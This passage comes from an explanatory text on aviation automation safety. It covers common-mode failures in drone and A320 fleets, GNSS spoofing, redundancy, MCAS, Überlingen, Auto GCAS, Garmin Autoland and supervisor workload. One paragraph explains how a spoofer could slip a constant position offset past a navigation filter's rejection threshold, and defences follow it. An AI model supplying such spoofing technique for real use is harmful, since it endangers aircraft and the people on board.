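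The second drone stayed at the base for more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. A rule that holds all departures on a route when contact with an aircraft ends unexpectedly would have kept it there, even if nobody knew about the crane. Such a rule would also stop deliveries after a brief radio dropout, so someone has to choose how long a silence must last before the rule applies. The published facts do not include what the remote supervisor saw, or whether Amazon had such a rule. The crane operator knew about the first collision at once and stopped work, but he was still assessing the collision when the second drone arrived.

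Onboard obstacle detection was a weaker safeguard for the second drone than it might appear. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) suggests that either the drones' autonomous systems failed or preflight planning did not account for the crane. If the first drone's sensors missed the crane's lattice boom from the west in clear morning light, the second drone's identical sensors were likely to miss it nine minutes later.

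Amazon resumed deliveries on 3 October. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Amazon drone deliveries to resume in Tolleson following crash*, an Amazon spokesperson said that an internal review had found no problem with the drones or their technology, and that the company had added "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two collisions with the same obstacle within minutes indicated a systemic problem.

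Both positions could be correct. If the drones worked as designed, their design requirements were inadequate, and the whole fleet shared them. More inspections help people find obstacles sooner, but they do not enable the first drone to warn the second. The NTSB's records on NTSB Reports do not give a probable cause for either collision.

### One software version in thousands of airliners

A fault in one airliner led to action on thousands of aircraft. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator, BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124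 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB text on NTSB Reports. The crew diverted to Tampa.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) identified the vulnerable equipment as one model of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104. The ELAC moves control surfaces on the tail and wings.

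A high-energy particle can change a single binary digit in a computer's memory or processor. If it flips the second digit of 00000101, for example, the stored number changes from 5 to 69. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains the usual defence, in which several channels do the same calculation and outvote the one with the error. Daniels and his colleagues added a software defence to the Airbus A380's landing gear by storing critical values in triplicate, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it. He suspects that L104 introduced a function without enough of this cross-checking, but he calls this a guess.

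Most specialists consider a cosmic ray a more likely cause than the sun, because no burst of solar protons was in progress in late October, according to SIDC, a solar data centre in Belgium. Cosmic rays strike aircraft one at a time, so even aircraft with the same weakness would fail at random moments. A solar storm, however, raises radiation across large regions and could cause failures in several aircraft within hours.

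About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, roughly half of the A320 family in service. According to industry sources quoted in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025), about two-thirds needed only a return to the previous software. Others presumably needed a different computer, since one of the two affected versions cannot load new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 US aircraft needed work, at three hours of labour each. Airlines had to complete the work before an aircraft's next passenger flight. By 1 December, Airbus counted fewer than 100 aircraft still waiting.

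Investigators have linked only one in-flight upset to the fault, but airlines had to ground thousands of aircraft over the same weekend. They could keep flying the rest because the aircraft were not all identical. AeroMorning reports that those with earlier software, or with a newer model of the computer, were unaffected.

The cause is less certain than some accounts suggest. Citing Airbus's alert, a regional working paper from ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, describes the vulnerability to radiation as the root cause. The NTSB's text describes the software design only as a possible contributing factor, and its investigation was still open. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which the European regulator EASA issued in July 2026, is equally cautious about the cause. It warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement could exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure.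 The directive keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install later approved computers.

### A false position for a whole region

A common cause of failure can also come from outside the aircraft. Satellite navigation signals are extremely faint when they reach an aircraft, so a modest transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming. Spoofing uses imitation signals to make a receiver calculate the wrong position or time. These signals are a false input, like the bad height readings at Pendleton, but they can reach every aircraft within range of the transmitter. A second satellite receiver on board is little help because it picks up the same signals.

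Both have become common near conflicts. Six countries around the Baltic told ICAO that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the region in the first four months of 2025. Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports between January and late August that year, compared with 55 in the whole of 2023, though some of this increase may reflect more diligent reporting.

Jamming is usually easier to handle than spoofing because the receiver loses its position and the software can switch to another source. A careful spoofer can get past the cut-off described earlier, which rejects any satellite reading more than 112 metres from the prediction. Suppose the spoofer always keeps the false position 50 metres to the same side of the predicted one. The filter accepts each reading and, with K at 0.2, moves its estimate 10 metres towards it. The next prediction starts from this wrong estimate,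 so the errors add up. At one update a second, the aircraft's estimate is 600 metres out after a minute.

A better defence is to compare the position calculated from satellite signals with a source that does not depend on satellites. Gyroscopes and accelerometers can track the aircraft's motion if the software does not keep correcting them with the false signal, but their errors grow, so they can replace satellite navigation only for a limited time. Airliners can measure their distance from ground beacons, and software can match camera images of the terrain with a map unless cloud or darkness hides the ground. Special antennas can reduce signals from the direction of a jammer. Europe's Galileo satellites now transmit data that lets a receiver check whether a navigation message is genuine, but this cannot stop jamming and may not detect a genuine signal that someone has recorded and retransmitted.

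A jammer that blocks satellite navigation can also block a pilotless aircraft's radio link to its supervisor. If the aircraft needs satellite navigation to follow its lost-link procedure, the link and the procedure fail together, although the designers may have counted them as separate safeguards. Spoofing can also mislead a supervisor whose map shows the position the aircraft reports.

### Correcting every copy at once

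However, a correction can also reach every copy of a program. An airline that finds a bad habit among its pilots has to retrain each of them, and some will slip back into it. Once engineers correct a program, every aircraft that receives the new version has the correction permanently. Airbus and the airlines dealt with more than 98 per cent of the affected aircraft in about three days, which no retraining programme could match. Over years of service, correcting every aircraft after each failure could make a fleet safer than one whose pilots learn separately.

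Preventing a repeat depends on someone noticing the first failure, understanding it and having time to act. Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the JetBlue flight, while Amazon had about seven minutes before the second drone took off. Stopping flights is quicker than correcting software, so grounding a fleet on suspicion may save more aircraft than updating it.

Updates can also introduce the fault, as at Pendleton, and EASA attributes the A320's susceptibility to an update too. Airlines could remove L104 quickly because they had an earlier version with a long service record. A new correction written under pressure has no such record, and a mistake in it would again affect the operator's whole fleet.

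### Different computers for the same job

Dissimilar redundancy gives the same job to channels that differ in design, so that a fault in one is less likely to exist in the other. The A320 already backs up its two ELACs this way, with computers of another type that have different processors and software and can move the elevators if both ELACs fail. Using dissimilar channels reduces b in the formula. If b falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a double failure becomes about ten times less likely, though still about a hundred times more likely than with fully independent channels.

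In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a missile-defence program from the same requirements, and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were mostly very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different people made mistakes in the same places. The programmers were students, so the exact rate of shared failures may be different for professional teams, but the reason for them is probably the same.

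Using separate teams also does not remove a fault in the specification they share. Even two excellent teams working from the delivery drone's faulty definition of "landed" would both write programs that cut the motors while a parcel hung below the drone. Besides different code, designers need different ways of detecting a landing, like the MK27's lidar and squat switches.

Two channels of different design will sometimes disagree even when both are working properly, because they round numbers or filter readings differently. Designers have to decide how large a disagreement counts as a failure and which channel then takes control. The changeover can also go wrong. BEA's notice suggests that the JetBlue aircraft pitched down during a switch between ELACs. Each additional design also needs its own development, testing and maintenance, which is easier to justify on an airliner than on a drone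 with a five-pound payload.

### Updating a few aircraft first

A cheaper protection is a staged update, in which the operator installs new software on a small part of the fleet and waits before updating the rest. If the update contains a fault that appears quickly, only those aircraft are at risk. The first group should fly in varied conditions, because a trial confined to Oregon might not have revealed the dust problem that Amazon found around Phoenix.

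Installing an update on a few aircraft first is a poor way to catch rare faults. If 6,000 airliners each make five flights a day, and an update causes an upset once in a million flights, the fleet would have an upset about every 33 days. If the airlines first install the update on 1 per cent of the aircraft, those 60 airliners make 300 flights a day and would take about nine years on average to produce one upset. Few operators would wait that long, so most rare faults will reach the full fleet.

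The delay is also harmful when the update repairs a known danger. EASA required the A320 software change on all affected aircraft at once rather than in stages, because any left with L104 would have stayed exposed. It could do so with some confidence because the replacement was an older version that had already flown. With a newly written repair, a regulator would have to weigh the known fault in the old software against unknown ones in the new, and might reasonably ground the fleet while a few aircraft test the repair.

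## Who can overrule whom

Whoever carries out a task may not have the final say over it. When a co-pilot flies an airliner, the captain can still take the controls. An autopilot may fly nine hours of a ten-hour flight, but a pilot can disconnect it by pressing a button. In some fighters, the pilot does nearly all the flying, but software can take over for a few seconds to keep the jet from hitting the ground. An override is the power to cancel another's action, and either a person or a system can have it over the other.

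### Levels and stages of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known scale of automation in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table applies the scale's ten levels to a thunderstorm on an aircraft's planned route.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the pilot finds and chooses a new route alone |
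| 2 | Lists all the possible routes |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one route |
| 5 | Flies the recommended route if the pilot approves |
| 6 | Flies it unless the pilot objects within a set time |
| 7 | Flies it, then informs the pilot |
| 8 | Flies it and informs the pilot only on request |
| 9 | Flies it and informs the pilot only if its own rules require this |
| 10 | Flies it and ignores the pilot |

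A person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the pilot learns afterwards. The scale does not specify whether a pilot who learns of the new route can still reverse it.

One number is also too crude for a task with several parts. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that most airliners carry and the predecessor of ACAS X, has an example of each:

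- **Gathering information:** TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose replies give their height and distance.
- **Analysing it:** TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed. Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.
- **Deciding:** TCAS chooses a climb or a descent and announces it to the crew. This announcement is a resolution advisory.
- **Acting:** On most airliners a pilot flies the manoeuvre, though on some newer Airbus models the autopilot can do it.

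A designer can automate the decision and leave the action to a person, or do the reverse. Neither framework specifies whose command prevails when the person and the software disagree.

### The argument for a human veto

A common answer is that a person should always have the last word. US law already makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and directly responsible for it, and it would be unfair to hold people responsible for something they cannot control. A pilot may also notice when one of the software's rules does not fit the situation.

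To hold in every case, however, the claim needs several premises:

- The person is able to act in time.
- When the person and the software disagree, the person understands the situation better.
- The person's command really does stop the software.
- If several people are involved, everyone knows whose word is final.

The claim also assumes that the person wants to land safely, which was not true of the co-pilot on Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015.

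### The 737 MAX: a veto that wore off

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. They tend to lift the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

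Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Pilots could move it back with a switch on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moves it back only 2, the stabiliser is 2 degrees out of position after four rounds.

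Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupted automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser, but Boeing bypassed that function for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back. The lasting override was a pair of cut-out switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing's existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser included them. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew whose aircraft had a faulty sensor used these switches and completed the flight.

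The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. They countered MCAS more than 20 times without using the cut-out switches, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Pilots had little chance of recognising the system. The head of Indonesia's investigation, quoted in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, said that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing had rejected an MCAS indicator light.

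Indonesia's final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), lists nine contributing factors. They include reliance on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The investigators concluded that this assumption was wrong, especially when MCAS activated repeatedly.

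After the crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for countering MCAS, but not formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the cut-out switches. The switches also disconnected the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser, leaving only a hand wheel, which the crew could not turn at the aircraft's high speed. They reconnected the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

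Investigators disagree about the crew's part in this crash. Ethiopia's final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), gives only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. BEA (2023) accepted the findings on MCAS but objected that the report had not properly analysed the crew's performance. The NTSB's argument has some support, because the crew had left the engines at high power, which made the hand wheel harder to turn. But an override that works only below a certain speed is a poor safeguard against software that pushes an aircraft into a dive.

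The crashes are strong evidence for giving pilots a veto they can use in practice. Both crews legally had the final say, but the design made it hard for them to override the software. Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

### Überlingen: opposite orders

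On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft had TCAS, and the two units coordinated by radio so that one would advise a climb and the other a descent. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

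| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; its TCAS announces "climb" and the Boeing's announces "descend" |
| 34 | The Boeing's crew switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS calls for a faster descent |
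| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS calls for a faster climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the contradiction. A co-pilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back on the column, but pushed it forward again after the controller repeated his instruction.

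Either order could have worked if both aircraft had followed the same plan. If two aircraft start at the same height and one climbs while the other descends, each at 1,500 feet a minute, they are 1,000 feet apart after 20 seconds. If both descend at that rate, they stay level with each other.

The controller had less information than TCAS. His radar picture refreshed only every few seconds, and he received no automatic message about what TCAS had advised. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left. BFU criticised his employer for tolerating for years the practice of one controller working alone during quiet periods at night while the other rested.

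The machine was right, but the Tupolev's crew had to choose between it and the controller, and the rules did not make clear which to follow. BFU found the international and national regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS Pilot's Guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority.

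In 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. Eleven days after Überlingen, Japan asked ICAO to clarify the rules. MiGFlug reports that ICAO did so in November 2003, giving a TCAS resolution advisory priority over a controller's instruction. The software can therefore overrule a human controller, but a crew may still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft.

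At least one crew has made the same choice despite the rule. On 10 June 2011, the crew of a small Hahn Air business jet began a TCAS climb near Fribourg, Switzerland, then reversed it because a controller had told them to descend. The jet passed 0.6 nautical miles from an Airbus A319, with 50 feet of vertical separation, according to SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011*. The pilots were experienced managers at the company, and the investigators found no explanation for their decision. Such reversals would probably be rarer if the autopilot flew the advisory, because the crew would have to disconnect the autopilot first.

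### Fighters that pull themselves up

The premise that a person can act in time fails when the pilot is unconscious. Hard turns in a fighter can drain blood from the pilot's brain and cause a blackout. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and survived because software took control of the aircraft.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually calculates the path a jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain and takes control when the path is about to meet the terrain. If a recovery needs 1,500 feet, and the jet is 1,600 feet above the ground and losing 500 feet a second, the recovery must begin within a fifth of a second, so the software cannot wait for approval.

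According to Air Combat Command, one of the US Air Force's design rules is that the system should activate only when it has to. This avoids interfering with low flying. It also makes activation a rough sign that the pilot is not alert or has lost track of the ground, because otherwise the pilot would normally have pulled up already.

The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre, as Defence Blog notes. In the F-16, the pilot does this by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick. But a disoriented pilot can also hold down the switch, perhaps believing that the aircraft is level and the software is wrong.

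Whether pilots should be able to cancel the software's manoeuvres depends on how much harm a needless manoeuvre does compared with a crash. Suppose the software takes control 100 times, 10 of them by mistake. Pilots cancel eight of the 10 needless manoeuvres, but also one of the 90 necessary ones, and that aircraft crashes. The cancel switch is then worth having only if eight needless manoeuvres do more harm than one crash.

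A needless pull-up does little harm over open desert, but in close formation it could cause a collision that destroys both jets. A false activation of MCAS was especially dangerous near the ground, where it could itself cause a crash. Pilots may also turn a system off altogether if they cannot interrupt it, which is another reason to give them a cancel switch.

Published counts of the aircraft Auto GCAS has saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither organisation dates its figure, so the lower one may be older. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the highest count, 15 aircraft, of which 12 are F-16s and three are F-22s.

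Someone has to judge whether each of these jets would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious, but less certain when the pilot was disoriented and might have recovered. AFRL also states that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths involve flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths, but the 98 per cent figure is a developer's estimate of what the system can do.

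### A conscious crew and an emergency landing system

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed its Emergency Autoland for light aircraft and business jets whose pilots can no longer fly. A passenger can activate the system by pressing a button, or it can activate itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. More than 2,500 aircraft now have it (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

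On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin turboprop, made the first complete Autoland flight in a real emergency. It left Aspen, Colorado, at about 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers, according to Daleo's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Another Garmin function began an emergency descent, which apparently activated Autoland. The pilots left it on, and it landed the aircraft near Denver at about 2:20 p.m.

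On the way, Autoland broadcast a radio message that included the words "pilot incapacitation", according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. Both pilots were conscious. The message looks like a specification fault, like the delivery drone's definition of "landed". The designers had treated any activation of Autoland as proof that nobody could fly, when this one showed only that the cabin had lost pressure.

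The crew also had trouble correcting the message. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that another pilot recorded a crew member saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio added that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to change it. In its first statement, reproduced in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the FAA reported that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

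Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the aircraft, defended the decision to leave Autoland on. It said the pilots were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and had to use all of the emergency system or none of it. It added that they monitored the system and were ready to take over. Lack of oxygen also affects judgement, often without the person noticing, so even pilots who had put their masks on quickly had some reason to doubt their own sense that they were fit to fly.

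The argument against the pilots starts with the flight manual, which limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". King Air Magazine describes the system as suitable for other emergencies too, but the manual's wording has more authority because the FAA approved it. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may use Autoland. US rules also let a pilot in command break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. The pilots certainly had an emergency, but if they could have flown the aircraft safely themselves, it is harder to show that the emergency required them to leave Autoland on.

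The limit in the manual has a technical basis. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability than they demand of an airliner's automatic landing system, because an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed will probably crash anyway. The manual also does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around, so pilots watching an approach go wrong might wait for the system to climb away.

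Whether pilots should leave Autoland on depends on how its risk of crashing compares with their own. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Autoland crashes once in 1,000 activations. That risk is well worth taking if the pilot is unconscious. But if two fit pilots would crash only once in 10,000 such flights, leaving it on makes the flight ten times more dangerous. If ice, mountains and a lack of oxygen raise the pilots' own risk to 1 in 100, Autoland is ten times safer. Pilots can reduce its risk further by monitoring it closely, provided that they can recognise a failure and take over in time.

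The decision seems defensible given what the crew knew. The safe landing adds little to the case for it because, by the 3/n formula, one success is consistent with almost any failure rate. Most of the evidence for Autoland comes from Garmin's test flights, which did not examine how a conscious crew would supervise it. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation business, told The Air Current that the company was learning from the event. The FAA said it was investigating, and so was the NTSB, according to AvBrief's headline, but neither agency appears to have published a finding.

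The Air Current argues that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told the publication that only people and organisations can be accountable. She also thinks it is generally safer to automate a function completely, because this leaves fewer opportunities for errors between person and machine. These two positions are hard to combine, because the more completely designers automate a task, the less control the accountable person has over it.

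### What an override needs

People should usually, but not always, be able to cancel what software does. An unconscious pilot cannot use a veto, and a controller who cannot see the TCAS advisories should not be able to overrule them. Any override, whether by a person or by software, needs a clear trigger, notice to the other party, a way to cancel it and a rule for resolving conflicts.

A trigger should measure the condition that justifies taking control. Auto GCAS nearly does this, because a jet about to hit a hillside needs to pull up regardless of the pilot's condition. Cabin pressure is much weaker evidence that a pilot is incapacitated. Garmin could have Autoland prompt the crew to confirm that they are awake, and change its radio message if they do. Their answer would not be conclusive, because a pilot short of oxygen might confirm out of habit.

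Everyone who may act on an aircraft needs to be told what its software is doing. At Überlingen, the controller needed to know about the advisories as soon as TCAS issued them, and a report from a busy crew was too slow. A message such as "landing abandoned, climbing to try again" might have stopped the pilot of Watchkeeper WK050 from cutting its engine. Crews also need to be told when software gives control back to them, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

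A cancel command should last until the person withdraws it, unlike the switch that stopped MCAS for only five seconds. It should also leave on everything else the person needs. The 737's cut-out switches stopped the faulty commands but also disabled the trim motor, and the King Air's crew could not regain their radio without giving up the automatic landing. Watchkeeper's Master Override also affected touchdown detection. Separate commands would avoid some of these problems, though each would add another switch to find in an emergency.

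The rule for resolving conflicting commands has to be set before the flight, and everyone involved has to train with it. Always obeying the latest command is a simple rule, but it is dangerous for a pilotless aircraft. Suppose a remote supervisor sends "descend" through a high-orbit satellite, and the command takes a quarter of a second to arrive. In that time, the aircraft detects traffic below and starts to climb. The supervisor's command arrives last but is based on older information, and obeying it could repeat the mistake of the Tupolev's crew.

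A better rule would make the aircraft reject ordinary height commands during an avoidance manoeuvre and immediately tell the supervisor why. The supervisor could still stop the manoeuvre with a separate command, which the aircraft would accept only after reporting the manoeuvre. This would be useful if, for example, the supervisor could see that the aircraft was avoiding a false radar return.

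## What a person needs in order to be a real safeguard

A person in the loop has to approve an action before the aircraft takes it, a person on the loop can stop an action, and a person out of the loop can do neither in time. A supervisor with a "stop" command has the authority to overrule the aircraft, but may notice the problem too late, misread it or be busy with another aircraft.

Suppose a pilotless aircraft with a dead engine picks a field to land in. If a supervisor is in the loop, the aircraft asks for approval and loses height while it waits. If the supervisor is on the loop, the aircraft turns towards the field at once, and the supervisor has perhaps 15 seconds to object before the aircraft is too low to reach another field. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to find the field on a map and notice the school beside it is out of the loop, even if the operating manual describes the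 role as on the loop.

On a single flight, the same supervisor can be in the loop for a change of route, on the loop for the landing, and out of the loop when the software cuts the motors. Even when the software needs a person's approval, that approval is a formality if the person has five seconds to answer each request and cannot see what the aircraft has detected, because they can do little except agree.

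To be a real safeguard, a person needs five things at the same moment:

- **Information:** signs that something is wrong, in a form the person can recognise.
- **Time:** enough of it to respond before the outcome is settled.
- **Skill:** the ability to work out what is happening and what to do about it.
- **Attention:** freedom from other tasks, and enough alertness to notice.
- **Power to act:** a command that has the intended effect.

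If each of the five conditions held independently on 90 per cent of occasions, all five would hold together on 59 per cent (0.9⁵). The figure would be higher if the failures tended to coincide, but never above 90 per cent.

### Counting the seconds

A supervisor can help only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + link delay < time left

The supervisor has only until the last moment a command would still work, which is usually some time before impact. The link delay includes both directions because the supervisor's picture is already old when it arrives. In an invented example with fairly generous figures, a supervisor might take 3 seconds to notice a problem, 5 to understand it and 2 to choose a response. A high-orbit satellite link adds half a second, for a total of 10.5 seconds.

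The first drone at Pendleton fell from 217 feet in under four seconds, ignoring drag, so no supervisor could have saved it. Flying higher would hardly have helped, because delivery drones generally stay below 400 feet, and a fall from there takes about five seconds. A 10.5-second response would come before impact only if the fall started above about 1,770 feet (540 metres), and restarting the motors would require more height.

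A cargo plane that loses its engine 8,000 feet above the ground and glides down at 800 feet a minute has ten minutes before it reaches the ground. A supervisor could be very useful in that time, for example by finding out which nearby airport has a clear runway.

Designers can shorten the response by removing the need for a diagnosis, as TCAS does when it tells a crew to climb or descend without explaining why. They can also give the supervisor more time by sounding the alarm earlier, but earlier predictions are less certain. Two aircraft that seem to be a minute from collision will often turn away on their own, so earlier alarms mean more false alarms, which take up the supervisor's attention.

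### One supervisor, several aircraft

If each of twelve aircraft needs three minutes of help an hour, the supervisor is busy for 36 minutes of every hour, or 60 per cent of the time. If the calls come at random, roughly six in ten will have to wait because the supervisor is dealing with another one.

The wait grows much faster than the fleet. Suppose each call takes a minute on average, with the lengths varying at random. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the average wait in minutes is the share of time the person is busy divided by the share they are idle. If they are busy 60 per cent of the time, the average wait is 0.6 / 0.4, or a minute and a half.

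| Aircraft | Supervisor busy | Average wait before help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 40% | 40 seconds |
| 12 | 60% | 1½ minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 minutes |

The model assumes that an aircraft waiting for help can make new calls. If it cannot, the waits are shorter, especially in the bottom rows. The model also assumes that the aircraft get into trouble independently, but a thunderstorm or a jammer can make all twelve call at once. The last would then wait about eleven minutes.

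Ranking the calls by urgency helps a good deal. If the software puts a failing engine ahead of a routine radio message, and the supervisor drops the message to deal with the engine, the engine waits only for other emergencies. But the software has to recognise an emergency, so there is still the problem that someone must define one in advance.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a paper on commanding groups of drones in plain language, explains that robotics researchers have long expressed the limit on how many robots one person can supervise in terms of the ratio between how long a robot can go without attention and how long it takes to service. One supervisor could handle 20 aircraft if each flew for 19 minutes between one-minute calls, but only if the calls never overlapped. The table shows why 20 is too many to plan for.

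Experiments also suggest that the number of aircraft is a poor measure of a supervisor's workload. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2025), which summarises research presented to a NASA working group, reports that communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did in the operations studied. This makes sense, since four aircraft that each need nine minutes of attention an hour keep a supervisor as busy as twelve that each need three.

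In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope when the number of drones they are watching changes from one clip to the next. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7. Compared with clips of the same size that followed no change, adding or removing two drones made little difference to accuracy, but after a reduction people tended to report equal or greater effort, even though several described the smaller number as a relief. Changes of eight had a clearer effect on accuracy, which fell after an increase and rose slightly after a reduction.

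A supervisor who takes over a colleague's aircraft all at once may therefore perform worst just after the handover. The evidence for this is thin, because the participants were volunteers recruited online rather than trained supervisors. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could do most of this kind of monitoring. In real operations, supervisors would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, which the study did not test.

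In the largest trial, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The person managed it, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations. The paper also notes that US rules for small drones limit a pilot to one aircraft at a time without a waiver. Those rules cover only drones under 55 pounds, so they do not determine how many of the heavier MK30s a pilot may supervise.

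Developers of larger aircraft are starting with fewer aircraft per supervisor. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports that NASA and Wisk, an air-taxi company, simulated one supervisor with three aircraft and measured response times, task delays, workload and situational awareness. These are the right measures, because a supervisor may feel comfortable and still respond too late.

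Adding a second supervisor does not double capacity, because the two have to agree on who is handling which aircraft. Boredom and fatigue also reduce attention, even when the queue is empty.

### Air France 447

A pilot on board may still fail to take over successfully from software. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, carrying 228 people. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. It was night, and the plane was at 35,000 feet, near the top of a slightly turbulent layer of cloud.

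Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings disagreed, the computers disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust and switched to a flight control mode without the usual stall protection. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

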